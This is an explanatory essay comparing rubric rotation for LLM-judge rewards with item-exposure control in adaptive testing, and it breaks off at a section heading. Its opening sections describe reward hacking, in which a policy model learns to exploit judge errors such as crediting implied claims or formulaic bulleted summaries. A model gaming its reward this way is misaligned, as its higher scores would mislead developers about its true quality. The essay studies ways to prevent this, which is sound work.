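# Rotating and rewriting LLM-judge rubrics against reward hacking, compared with exposure control in testing

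## Judges, rubrics and test items: the background

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways of turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can score an answer by comparing it with the correct result or running a test suite. Answers to a question about a patient's symptoms cannot be checked this way, so developers increasingly use a second language model, the judge, to score such answers against a list of written criteria. Judges make mistakes, and the model being trained, called the policy, can learn to gain points from those mistakes instead of answering better.

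Testing organisations face a related problem. Once a question from an admissions or licensing test circulates among candidates, a correct answer no longer shows that the candidate has the skill. Testing programmes therefore limit how often each question appears, rotate questions and write replacements. An obvious proposal is to change a judge's criteria often as well, so that the policy has nothing stable to exploit. Whether this works depends on how closely a training criterion resembles a test question.

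### From verdicts to a reward

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from a language model less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI work of 2022 replaced the people with a language model, an approach that became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The model judged each comparison by a principle drawn at random from a written list, so the method varied its criterion from the start. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found AI feedback about as effective as human feedback for summarising and for dialogue. They also tried taking the reward directly from an off-the-shelf language model during training, without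 a separate reward model, and this did better than the usual AI-feedback recipe.

Rubric rewards keep that direct arrangement and give the judge something more definite to do. A criterion is one statement that a response either meets or fails to meet, and a rubric is the weighted list of criteria for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of some 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. The models worked from a reference answer and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge finds that response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the criterion and 0 if not. The reward is then

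$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so the maximum reward is the same for long and short rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also allows negative weights. A criterion that describes a fault and has weight −2 adds 2 to the numerator when the response avoids the fault, and the denominator sums the absolute values of the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also let the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating out of ten. That variant scored best in their comparisons, but it doesn't show what each criterion contributed. With the explicit sum, a developer can remove one criterion and know exactly what has changed in the reward.

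Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The rubric has three criteria: the response states that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or make the tablets less effective (essential, weight 1.0), it tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist (important, 0.7), and it names another painkiller (optional, 0.3). The weights for these labels come from Gunjal and colleagues. The policy writes four responses, and the judge checks each against all three criteria, giving twelve verdicts.

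| Response | States the risk (1.0) | Refers to a doctor or pharmacist (0.7) | Names an alternative (0.3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | +1.31 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.85 | +0.63 |
| C | yes | no | no | 0.50 | −0.97 |
| D | no | yes | yes | 0.50 | −0.97 |

The last column comes from group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics and which most rubric experiments have adopted. A reward of 0.85 means little by itself, being poor on an easy prompt and excellent on a hard one. GRPO therefore compares responses to the same prompt with one another. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

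$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here the mean is 0.7125 and the standard deviation is 0.219. The result depends on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four would give +1.14, +0.54, −0.84 and −0.84. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator for groups whose rewards are all nearly equal.

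The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Every token of a response receives the same advantage, so if response A happens to open with a cheerful greeting, the greeting becomes more likely along with the medical content. A criterion that all four responses meet, or that all four fail, adds the same amount to each reward, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean and doesn't affect the advantages.

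Response D never states the risk, but its advice to see a pharmacist implies that there is one, so the judge might wrongly credit the essential criterion. D's reward would then rise to 1.00, and the four advantages would become +0.80, +0.06, −1.65 and +0.80. The update would push towards D as strongly as towards A, and barely towards B, which does state the risk. Because the advantages in a group always sum to zero, a wrong verdict on one response changes the advantages of all the others.

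### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. A single lucky response, such as D, is an accident. It becomes hacking when the policy writes such responses more and more often because the judge scores them highly. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. The summary satisfies the criterion "well-organized" on every prompt that includes it, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

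Detecting this requires a second judge whose scores are never used in training. Yang and colleagues grade each response twice. The training judge gives the proxy score, and a stronger model from a different family gives the gold score. The stronger judge costs about twenty times as much, so it does not replace the training judge. The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the two scores, and overclaim is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects. After the wrong verdict, response D has a proxy score of 1.00. If the stronger judge does not make the same error, the gold score is 0.50 and the overclaim is one in three.

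The stronger judge is called "gold", but it also makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore track how the gap between the gold and proxy scores changes, rather than how large it is. A constant bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve up or down, but it could not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. They acknowledge that the same pattern could still appear if the gold judge's errors change along with the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three judges from different companies and count a credit as wrong only when all three reject it. They also distinguish cases where the training judge misapplies a criterion, as with response D, from cases where the rubric leaves something out. If response A included an invented dosage, even a strong judge could give it full marks, because no criterion in the ibuprofen rubric mentions dosage. To find such omissions,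 Mahmoud and colleagues ask judges without a rubric which response is better.

The classic measurement of the problem predates rubric rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the experimenters trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised policies against the imitations and watched the score from the original. It rose at first and later fell. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, $d$. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

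$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early benefit and $\beta$ the later damage. The curve peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$, and beyond that point further training does harm. The size of the reward model hardly affected $\alpha$ and worked almost wholly through $\beta$. Yang and colleagues have since found the same rise and fall with rubrics. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the word "overoptimization" for the falling stretch, where a higher proxy score strictly means lower true reward. Reward hacking in the sense used here begins earlier, when the proxy score rises and the gold score has merely stopped.

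Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy improves at what the judge measures, even on new prompts, but the measure itself is wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) instead describes exploitation as overfitting to a single rubric, which a developer normally takes from a distribution of reasonable rubrics for the prompt. Drawing a different rubric each time is the obvious cure on that account, but on Lambert's it helps only if the new rubric errs in a different direction. There is some reason to doubt that it will. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that language-model judges tend to favour long responses and responses in their own style, and neither tendency is tied to a particular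 criterion. Averaging over many verdicts reduces noise but not bias, and Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias.

### Item banks and adaptive tests

In testing, an item is a single question, and an item bank is the stock of questions a programme uses to build its tests. For each item, the bank records the wording, the correct answer, the history of use and statistics from earlier test takers, especially how difficult the item is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. These statistics are expensive to collect because a programme has to try each item out on a large group before counting it towards anybody's score.

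An adaptive test chooses items one at a time for each candidate, whereas a conventional test gives everyone the same items. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the cycle. The computer estimates the candidate's ability from the answers so far, picks the item that is most informative at that ability level, records the answer and estimates again. The most informative items are those the candidate has about an even chance of answering correctly, while items the candidate is sure to get right or sure to get wrong add no information. Adaptive tests need fewer items than conventional ones for the same accuracy, and large admissions tests such as the GRE and GMAT have used adaptive testing.

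The choice of the most informative item has an awkward side effect, and a little algebra shows where it comes from. Item response theory, the standard statistical model in this field, describes an item by its difficulty $b$ and its discrimination $a$. Leaving guessing aside, a candidate of ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability

$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

and the item's information about that candidate is $a^2P(1-P)$. Discrimination enters as a square. At its own difficulty, where $P$ is one half, an item with $a=1$ carries information of 0.25 and an item with $a=2$ carries 1.00. The sharper item keeps its lead over a wide range. It still beats a perfectly matched item with $a=1$ for any candidate within about 1.3 units of its difficulty. If abilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one unit, centred on the sharp item's difficulty, that covers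 about four candidates in five.

An algorithm that always picks the most informative item will therefore give the same few items to most candidates and leave much of the bank unused. An item's exposure rate is the share of test takers who are given it. When this rate is high, candidates who have sat the test can pass the item on to many who have not, which spreads preknowledge (knowledge of an item before sitting the test). In the model, $P$ then no longer depends on $\theta$, because weak candidates who have seen the item answer it as well as strong ones. The most informative items are the most likely to be compromised in this way, so adaptive tests need rules that limit how often each item is selected.

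Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) apply these methods directly to rubrics in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They start from the problem that two responses, like C and D, can earn the same number of points from different patterns of verdicts. Their method treats each criterion as a test item. A network predicts the criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and the reward is the level of quality that best explains the full pattern of verdicts, given a prior assumption about how quality varies. The method also uses these estimates to choose the most informative criteria for the responses being judged, so the judge can skip the rest. Averaged over four datasets, training with half the usual number of criteria came within 0.1 percentage points of the ordinary method with full judging, though each condition had only one training run.

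Yazdani and colleagues want a reward that is more precise and takes fewer resources to compute, and do not aim to protect it against hacking. Their model assumes that a response's chance of meeting any criterion rises with its quality, just as test models assume that a test taker's chance of answering an item correctly rises with ability. A criterion that the policy can satisfy by a trick breaks the first assumption in the same way that a leaked item breaks the second.

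### The argument from testing to rubrics

In this analogy, a criterion corresponds to a test item, and a pool of criteria or judges corresponds to the item bank. Rotation means changing which members of an existing pool are in use, and rewriting means replacing them with new ones. The policy corresponds to the whole population of test takers, including the channels through which they talk to each other. It is normally given the prompt but not the rubric, so it learns about a criterion through rewards, and each update carries what it has learned into every later response.

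The case for expecting rotation and rewriting to protect training as they protect tests has four premises.

1. The damage comes from repeated use of the same criteria. A new item does no harm on its first day, and the trouble grows with the number of people who have met it. Yang and colleagues make the parallel claim about training: "A criterion rewarded identically at every step is a stable target". Once the policy has found a cheap way to satisfy it, every later step reinforces the shortcut, and if the criterion is a generic one that recurs across prompts, so does every prompt that contains it.

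2. Limiting the use of each criterion keeps what can be learned about it too small to matter. If few candidates see an item, a later candidate is unlikely to have heard of it. If a criterion counts on only one training step in five, a trick that works on that criterion alone pays a fifth as often. The premise needs more than slower learning, however. At the end of the run, the policy must still have learned too little about any one criterion to distort its answers.

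3. Replacement criteria measure the same quality as those they replace. Testing programmes try new items out and place them on the scale of the old ones, so that a score means the same whichever items a candidate received. A new criterion for the ibuprofen prompt would likewise have to favour the answers that a good pharmacist would favour. If it rewards something else, the policy will follow it there.

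4. What is learned about one criterion does not help on the others. A candidate who has memorised the answer to one leaked algebra item gains nothing on the next item. For rubrics, the premise says that the trick which earned response D its undeserved point for stating the risk would earn nothing on a criterion about side effects or dosage. It excludes a shared error, meaning a mistake common to all the criteria or judges in a pool, such as a judge's readiness to credit any claim that a response merely implies.

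## How adaptive tests limit the use of each item

Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, simulated an adaptive test that always picks the most informative item. Each of 7,000 simulated candidates received 20 items from a bank of 360 ACT mathematics items. The algorithm never used 61% of the bank, while at least one item appeared on all 7,000 tests.

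Much of this concentration occurs because highly discriminating items are selected across a wide range of ability estimates, and the starting point adds to it. Nothing distinguishes candidates before the first answer, so simulations of this kind usually give them all the same initial ability estimate, and therefore the same first item. The second item depends only on whether the first answer was right, so at most two items can appear second and at most four can appear third.

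The exposure rates in a bank add up to the length of the test, because each candidate answers that many items. In the ACT simulation they add up to 20 across 360 items, so the average rate is 5.6% whatever rule selects the items. An exposure rule can therefore only shift use from some items to others, and it cannot hold every item's rate below the average.

The exposure rates also determine the test overlap, which is the average share of items that two candidates have in common. Write $e_i$ for the exposure rate of item $i$, $k$ for the test length, and $\bar e$ and $s^2$ for the mean and variance of the exposure rates across the bank. Two randomly chosen candidates both receive item $i$ with probability $e_i^2$, so with a large number of candidates the overlap is

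$$T=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e_i^2=\bar e+\frac{s^2}{\bar e}.$$

The first term is the overlap that random selection would produce, and the second grows as use becomes more uneven. In the ACT simulation the variance was 0.0138, which gives an overlap of 30%. A candidate who described all 20 questions to a friend would on average have covered six of the friend's questions, compared with about one under random selection.

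Enlarging the item bank does little by itself to reduce overlap. Chen and colleagues report another set of simulations, with a 30-item test and no exposure rule, in which doubling the bank from 360 to 720 items reduced the overlap only from 37% to 34%. Stocking (1993) notes in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* that conventional tests rely on administrative rules limiting how often a programme may reuse a test form and how often a candidate may retake the test. An adaptive test that runs continually from one expensive bank needs further protection, and most methods build it into item selection.

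### Random choice among the best items

The simplest remedy is to stop always choosing the most informative item. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes a 1983 rule that draws the first item at random from the five most informative, the second from the four most informative, and so on, until it returns to choosing the best item from the fifth onwards. This varies the items at the start of the test but does not limit the exposure of items given later. In the simulations of 30-item tests with a pool of 360 items, the rule lowered the highest exposure rate from 100% to 72% and the average overlap by less than one percentage point.

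Randomesque selection, which Kingsbury and Zara proposed in 1989, continues the random draw throughout the test. At each step, the computer picks an item at random from the most informative unused ones, say the best five. After the candidate answers, it updates the ability estimate and makes a new list.

The method is easy to run, but it doesn't cap how often an item is used. An item that the computer passes over at one step often remains on the list at the next. If it stays among the best five for five steps in a row, the candidate has a $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, chance of receiving it at some point. A larger group spreads use more widely but includes less informative items, and programmes have to find a suitable size by trial and error. Georgiadou and colleagues review simulations by Davis, using items with several score levels, in which groups of six were effective and groups of three were too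 small.

### The Sympson–Hetter method

Sympson and Hetter presented a method with an explicit ceiling at a military testing conference in 1985. It separates two events, the algorithm's selection of an item as the best one for a candidate and the actual administration of the item:

$$P(\text{administered})=P(\text{selected})\times P(\text{administered}\mid\text{selected}).$$

The bank and the selection rule determine the first factor on the right. The testing programme sets the second, which acts as a pass probability for the item. If the ceiling is 0.20 and the algorithm selects an item for 60% of test takers, the pass probability must be $0.20/0.60$, or one third. If the algorithm selects an item for fewer than 20% of test takers, the pass probability can be 1.

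During a live test, the computer selects the most informative item and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no larger than the item's pass probability, the candidate receives the item. Otherwise the computer sets the item aside for the rest of that candidate's test and repeats the draw with the next most informative item.

The pass probabilities are hard to find because each rejection sends a candidate to another item. In a simplified test of one question and 1,000 simulated candidates, 600 would receive item A without a ceiling, 150 would receive item B, and the other 250 would receive various other items. With a ceiling of 20%, the first simulation therefore gives a pass probability of one third for A and 1 for B. In a second simulation with these values, 200 candidates receive A and 400 move on. If B is the next best item for all 400, the algorithm selects B for 550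 candidates and gives it to every one of them, so B's exposure rate rises from 15% to 55%. B now needs a pass probability of $0.20/0.55$, or 0.36. That sends 350 candidates on to a third item, which may then exceed the ceiling too.

The programme has to keep simulating and adjusting until the rates settle. Van der Linden (2003), in *Some Alternatives to Sympson-Hetter Item-Exposure Control in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, identifies formal properties of the method that explain why this can take a long time and why the final values may still let some rates exceed the ceiling. The programme also has to repeat the process whenever the bank or the candidate population changes appreciably. Georgiadou and colleagues cite a study by Chang and Harris of a related method that also sets its values by simulation, in which deleting a single item made the values for the remaining items unsuitable.

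Still, the method largely works as intended. In the ACT simulation, a Sympson–Hetter ceiling of 20%, combined with a rule that balanced the test's content, held the highest exposure rate to 20.8%. The share of unused items fell from 61% to 22%, and the average overlap fell from 30% to under 10%. Content balancing alone had little effect, leaving 63% of the items unused and an overlap of 26%.

### Keeping the sharpest items for later

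Chang and Ying's a-stratified method of 1999 addresses the cause of the concentration more directly. The programme sorts the bank into strata by discrimination, whose symbol is $a$, and divides the test into the same number of stages. Each stage draws on one stratum, starting with the least discriminating and ending with the most. Within a stratum, the programme picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate, regardless of the item's discrimination.

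Using less discriminating items first makes sense because a highly discriminating item is informative only near its own difficulty, and early ability estimates can be far off. Suppose the computer chooses an item whose difficulty matches its estimate, but the candidate's true ability is two units away. An item with discrimination $a=2$ then yields information of 0.07, while an item with $a=1$ yields 0.10. If the estimate were exactly right, they would yield 1.00 and 0.25. By the end of the test, the estimate is usually good enough to make full use of the more discriminating item.

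Stratification brings neglected items into use, but like randomesque selection, it doesn't cap how often each item is used. If few items in a layer have the right difficulty, a large share of candidates still see them. Later versions balance difficulty across the layers, temporarily freeze items that have exceeded a target exposure rate, or add Sympson–Hetter pass probabilities within each layer. Stratification also reduces accuracy. In *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Gu, Ling and Qu (2019) note that the original method can underuse the most discriminating items late in the test, and that drawing more items from the upper layers improves precision.

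The evidence on how well stratification works is mixed. Georgiadou and colleagues report that it reduced exposure and overlap with minimal loss of precision in one set of simulations with multi-level scoring, but performed poorly on every measure in another such set.

### Ceilings that adjust themselves

Random ineligibility constraints avoid the long preparatory simulations. Van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002) describe the method in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, a research report that became a journal article in 2004. Before a candidate begins, the computer randomly decides, separately for each item, whether the item is eligible for that candidate. The candidate then takes an ordinary adaptive test that uses only the eligible items.

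The calculation uses the same identity as Sympson–Hetter, with eligibility in place of selection. If $e_{\max}$ is the ceiling, the probability of eligibility should be

$$P(\text{eligible})=\min\left(1,\;\frac{e_{\max}}{P(\text{administered}\mid\text{eligible})}\right).$$

The computer estimates the denominator from the live test. Suppose an item has been eligible for 500 candidates and 300 of them, or 60%, have received it. With a ceiling of 0.20, the item will be eligible for the next candidate with probability 0.20/0.60, or one third. The computer updates the counts after every candidate. If restricting one item causes the test to use a neighbouring item more, a larger share of the candidates for whom the neighbour is eligible will receive it, and the computer will lower its probability of eligibility without any new simulation.

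Operational tests must also satisfy rules about content, format and length, and banning items at random could make those rules impossible to meet. Van der Linden and Veldkamp handle this with a shadow test. Before each question, the computer assembles a complete test that contains every item the candidate has already answered, satisfies all the rules and is as informative as possible at the current estimate of the candidate's ability. It gives the candidate the best unanswered item from this shadow test and returns the others to the bank. Banning an item adds a rule that the shadow test may not contain it. If no test can satisfy all the rules, the computer drops the bans for that candidate, and the updates later compensate for the extra exposure.

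They tried the method on a bank of 753 items from the Law School Admission Test, with a 50-item adaptive test and an exposure ceiling of 25%. Many items came in sets that shared a passage, so exposure was controlled for the passage instead of for each question in the set. Without control, 38 of the 353 single items and passages exceeded the ceiling, and their average exposure rate was 70%. With control, only a few exceeded it, at random and by less than one percentage point. The rates were stable after 1,000 simulated candidates. Control hardly changed the errors in the ability estimates, and a test could still be assembled for every candidate.

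Because the probabilities adjust to the bank in use, a programme can remove a stolen item and add a new one without closing the test. It can also set a lower ceiling for items that are easy to memorise, or for testing sites where theft is more likely. Van der Linden and Choi (2020), in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, refined the method in three ways. First, they changed how it starts and made exposure rates respond faster to the updates. Second, they accounted for uncertainty about a candidate's ability when the ceiling depends on ability. Third, they used the "big M" technique from optimisation, which replaces an absolute ban with a very heavy penalty, for the rare case in which bans make a test impossible.

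### Exposure among candidates of similar ability

An item can stay under a ceiling on its overall exposure rate and still be used very heavily within one group. Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, cites a simulation by Stocking and Lewis in which a very difficult item had an overall exposure rate of 20%, but a rate approaching 100% among high-ability simulated test takers. This can happen because an adaptive test gives hard items mainly to strong candidates. An item given to everyone in the top fifth and to nobody else has an overall exposure rate of 20%. A strong candidate could then predict that a friend of similar ability would get the same question.

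Stocking and Lewis (1998), in *Controlling Item Exposure Conditional on Ability in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, therefore gave each item a separate control value for each level of ability. The item above might need a low pass probability for strong candidates but no restriction for weak ones, who would seldom receive it anyway. Davey and Parshall had proposed a different conditional control in 1995, in which an item's pass probability depends on which items the candidate has already received, so that the same clusters of items don't keep appearing together.

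Controlling exposure by ability is difficult in practice because the simulation that sets the values uses each simulated candidate's true ability, while the live test has only an estimate, which is poor at the start. Stocking and Lewis later found that this discrepancy made it impossible to meet separate targets for separate ability levels. Setting the values by estimated ability solved only part of the problem. *Conditional item-exposure control in adaptive testing using item-ineligibility probabilities* extends van der Linden and Veldkamp's own method to ability levels, with eligibility probabilities that adjust automatically at each level.

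### What the comparisons found

Chen and colleagues reproduce results from Chang's 1998 doctoral dissertation, which compared five methods under the same conditions. The figures below are for a 30-item test drawn from a bank of 360, with a target ceiling of 10% in the Sympson–Hetter condition. Random selection would give an average overlap of 8.3%.

| Method | Highest exposure rate | Average overlap | Largest overlap between any two tests |
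|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No control | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Random choice for the first four items | 72% | 36% | 100% |
| Sympson–Hetter | 14% | 10% | 60% |
| Stocking–Lewis, one value per item | 13% | 10% | 63% |
| Davey–Parshall | 13% | 10% | 40% |
| Stocking–Lewis, values by ability | 10% | 9% | 33% |

The methods with explicit control values produce similar average overlap between candidates' tests, but their maximum overlap differs. Under Sympson–Hetter, two simulated candidates shared as many as 18 of their 30 items, compared with 10 under control by ability.

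*Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (2009) also found little difference on most measures between three rules that enforce a single maximum exposure rate. Sympson–Hetter, random ineligibility and a rule that bars any item already at the limit gave almost identical overlap and accuracy. Sympson–Hetter was the worst at keeping items within the limit, and the strict bar was the best. However, the strict bar had problems with overlap between candidates tested in sequence, so the paper recommended random ineligibility.

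Putting a ceiling on the use of popular items does not bring the unpopular ones into use. In *Multiple Maximum Exposure Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Barrada, Veldkamp and Olea simulated a 25-item test from banks of 500 items. With random ineligibility and a ceiling of 25%, about 60% of the items were still never used. When the most informative items were ineligible, candidates got the next most informative ones, so use did not spread much further down the list. In *Constructing rotating item pools for constrained adaptive testing*, Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden (2004) regard this as a general limit of probabilistic ceilings and propose rotating pools instead.

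Barrada and colleagues kept the ceilings but made them much tighter at the start of the test. No item could open the test for more than about one candidate in 500, and the limit on cumulative exposure then rose to 25% by the last question. Every item was used. With a suitable schedule, overlap fell by 40%, while the typical error in the ability estimate rose by less than 0.01 on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about one. In an operational bank of 197 English grammar items, overlap fell by 27% and error rose by about 0.01. As with stratification, the early randomness added little error because the first estimates were rough anyway and the best items were still available later.

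Leroux, Lopez and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model*, found a similar advantage for a procedure that combines a ceiling with random selection that fades as the test proceeds. This procedure used almost the whole bank, while randomesque selection, Sympson–Hetter and no control used at most about 52% of a large bank and 80% of a small one. Precision was similar across the procedures.

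Other comparisons found a larger loss of precision. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* (2003) reports a clear trade-off between exposure control and precision, with no method best on every criterion. Georgiadou and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which control by ability gave the lowest overlap but lost some precision, particularly for very weak and very strong candidates. Few items suit these candidates, so replacing the best one reduces precision more.

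Comparing the ceiling with the average exposure rate, which is the lowest a ceiling can be, helps reconcile these results. In the law school simulation, the average was 50/753, or 6.6%, and the ceiling was nearly four times as high. Only a small group of items had to be used less often, and good substitutes were available. In the simulations in the table, the average was 8.3% and the ceiling was 10%, which forces the algorithm to use almost the whole bank almost equally. A programme with a large bank and a loose ceiling can expect to lose little accuracy, but this may not hold if it halves the bank or the ceiling.

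All these studies measure exposure and accuracy using simulated candidates, who answer according to the statistical model and never hear about a question from someone else. The comparisons are good evidence that the algorithms can control exposure rates, but they do not measure how much cheating a given exposure ceiling prevents.

### The Duolingo English Test

*S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system for the Duolingo English Test and applies it to two kinds of vocabulary question. The system is mainly meant to introduce new items without a separate trial period. A model predicts a new item's difficulty and discrimination from its features, and the system records how uncertain the prediction is. Answers to the item count for less in a candidate's score while that uncertainty is large.

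Before each question, the system draws a plausible difficulty and discrimination for every item from its current uncertainty about that item. It then calculates $I_j$, the information that item $j$ would be expected to give about the candidate if those values were correct. A new item sometimes gets a favourable draw, and the system then tends to use it and learns more about it. Instead of always giving the item with the largest $I_j$, the system selects item $j$ with probability

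$$p_j\propto w_j\,I_j^{\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ controls how strongly selection favours informative items. If two items have equal weights and expected information of 1.00 and 0.25, they are equally likely to be chosen when $\beta=0$. The first is four times as likely as the second when $\beta=1$, and sixteen times as likely when $\beta=2$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the rule returns to choosing the most informative item. The weight $w_j$ serves the same purpose as a Sympson–Hetter pass probability. With $\beta=1$, giving the first item a quarter of the second's weight would make the two equally likely again.

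Sharpnack and colleagues judge the item bank by four measures. Maximum exposure is the highest exposure rate of any item, and they give about 20% as a common standard in high-stakes testing. Maximum conditional exposure is the highest rate within any ability group, which would reveal the item that Stocking and Lewis found. Adjusted effective bank size is the number of equally used items that would give the same spread of use, as measured by entropy. The fourth is the share of items that appear in fewer than 0.1% of sessions. They use simulations to set the weights so that both maximums stay under their ceilings, and choose $\beta$ in an outer round of adjustment to meet the targets for bank size and rarely used items.

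In 100,000 simulated sessions, the target for maximum exposure was 1%, far stricter than the common standard. The observed maximum was slightly higher, between 1.09% and 1.24%. Maximum conditional exposure stayed below 6%, against a target of 10%. The effective bank size was between 294 and 302 out of a theoretical maximum of 595, so use was still far from even.

The correlation between estimated and true ability ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, depending on the question type and scoring method. A version that used a single best estimate of each item's difficulty and discrimination did about equally well, so trying out uncertain items did not noticeably harm the scores. But both versions had the same exposure control, so the comparison does not measure how much the 1% target reduces accuracy.

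### What a ceiling presupposes

A 20% ceiling protects an item because at least four in five candidates never receive it, and those who do see only a small part of the bank. In the ACT simulation with Sympson–Hetter control, a candidate saw 20 of the 360 items and had about two of them in common with the next candidate, so someone who passed on all 20 could give only modest help.

The protection weakens when candidates pool what they remember. If an item has an exposure rate of 20%, the chance that at least one of ten independent informants has seen it is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The same calculation applies to one person who sits the test ten times, if each sitting draws on the bank independently. Total exposure also grows even when the rate stays constant. After 100,000 candidates, 20,000 people have seen an item held at 20%. A ceiling on the rate does not limit this total. Van der Linden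 and Veldkamp suggest replacing parts of a bank once the absolute number of exposures reaches a set level.

A policy in training pools all its exposures to a criterion, because every update changes the same model. A criterion that counts on one step in five still counts on 200 steps in a run of 1,000. Whether 200 is few enough to prevent exploitation depends on how many rewarded examples the policy needs to learn to exploit the criterion, which exposure rates do not measure.

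Rubrics are also short compared with item banks. If a judge scores four of a rubric's ten criteria at a time, their average exposure rate is 40%, and no selection rule can bring all ten below that. To match the ratio of bank to test in the ACT simulation, the judge would need 72 criteria for the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics had between 7 and 20. Even with 72 criteria, reinforcement learning could not use the limit on retakes that Stocking describes as an administrative protection for conventional tests, because the policy learns through repeated attempts.

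## Rotating item pools and rewriting items

Even under a ceiling, the number of people who have seen an item keeps growing, so testing programmes combine ceilings with other measures. Some divide a large bank into smaller pools and rotate them. Programmes also retire old items and write replacements. To make replacements cheaply, some use a template to generate variants of an existing item, which testing researchers call item cloning. Rotation adds no items to the bank, but replacements, including clones, have no history, so the programme has to check whether they measure the same skill as the old items.

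### Building pools that match

If a programme split its bank carelessly, one pool could end up with harder items than another, and a candidate's score would depend on the pool. Ariel and colleagues avoid this with a two-stage procedure, adapted from a 1950 method for splitting one test into equivalent halves. In the first stage, the computer sorts the bank into small sets of near-twins. It measures the distance between items $i$ and $j$ as

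$$\delta_{ij}=|a_i-a_j|+w\,|b_i-b_j|,$$

where $a$ is discrimination, $b$ is difficulty and $w$ corrects for their different scales, and it looks for the grouping with the smallest total distance within sets. For four pools with no items in common, each set contains four items. In the second stage, the computer sends each member of a set to a different pool. It picks the assignment that makes the pools' total information as equal as possible at several ability levels, and it can balance question types and word counts at the same time.

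A trial of the procedure used 2,131 items from the Law School Admission Test, with a 24-item adaptive test and no exposure ceiling. When the test drew on the whole bank, at least one item was shown to every simulated candidate, an exposure rate of 100%. With four separate pools, the highest exposure rate fell below 30%. This is roughly as expected, because an item in only one of four pools can reach only about a quarter of the candidates. Errors in the ability estimates rose slightly. Elaborate optimisation did no better than simpler ways of forming the sets and assigning their items.

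Separate pools did little to increase the use of neglected items, however, and about 1,500 of the 2,131 items never appeared on any test, with or without pools. Ariel and colleagues therefore let the pools overlap, putting each popular item in one pool and neglected items in several. A shortage of certain item types had limited them to four separate pools, but sharing items let them build six or eight. Suppose that 120 items in a bank are popular. With four pools, each would contain 30 of them, enough to fill a 24-item test. With eight, each would contain only 15, so every test would need at least nine items from the rest of the bank.

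How well this works depends on which items count as popular. One rule put each item with an exposure rate above 50% in an earlier simulation into only one pool, and every other item into all pools. Another rule assigned items by discrimination, with the most discriminating items in one pool each, the next most discriminating in two, and so on. The first rule spread use more evenly but gave slightly larger errors. The second left more good items in each pool, so the test still hardly used the weakest ones. Ariel and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy small enough that a slightly longer test could make up for it. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of overlap from the effect of having more pools.

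### Rotation compared with a tighter ceiling

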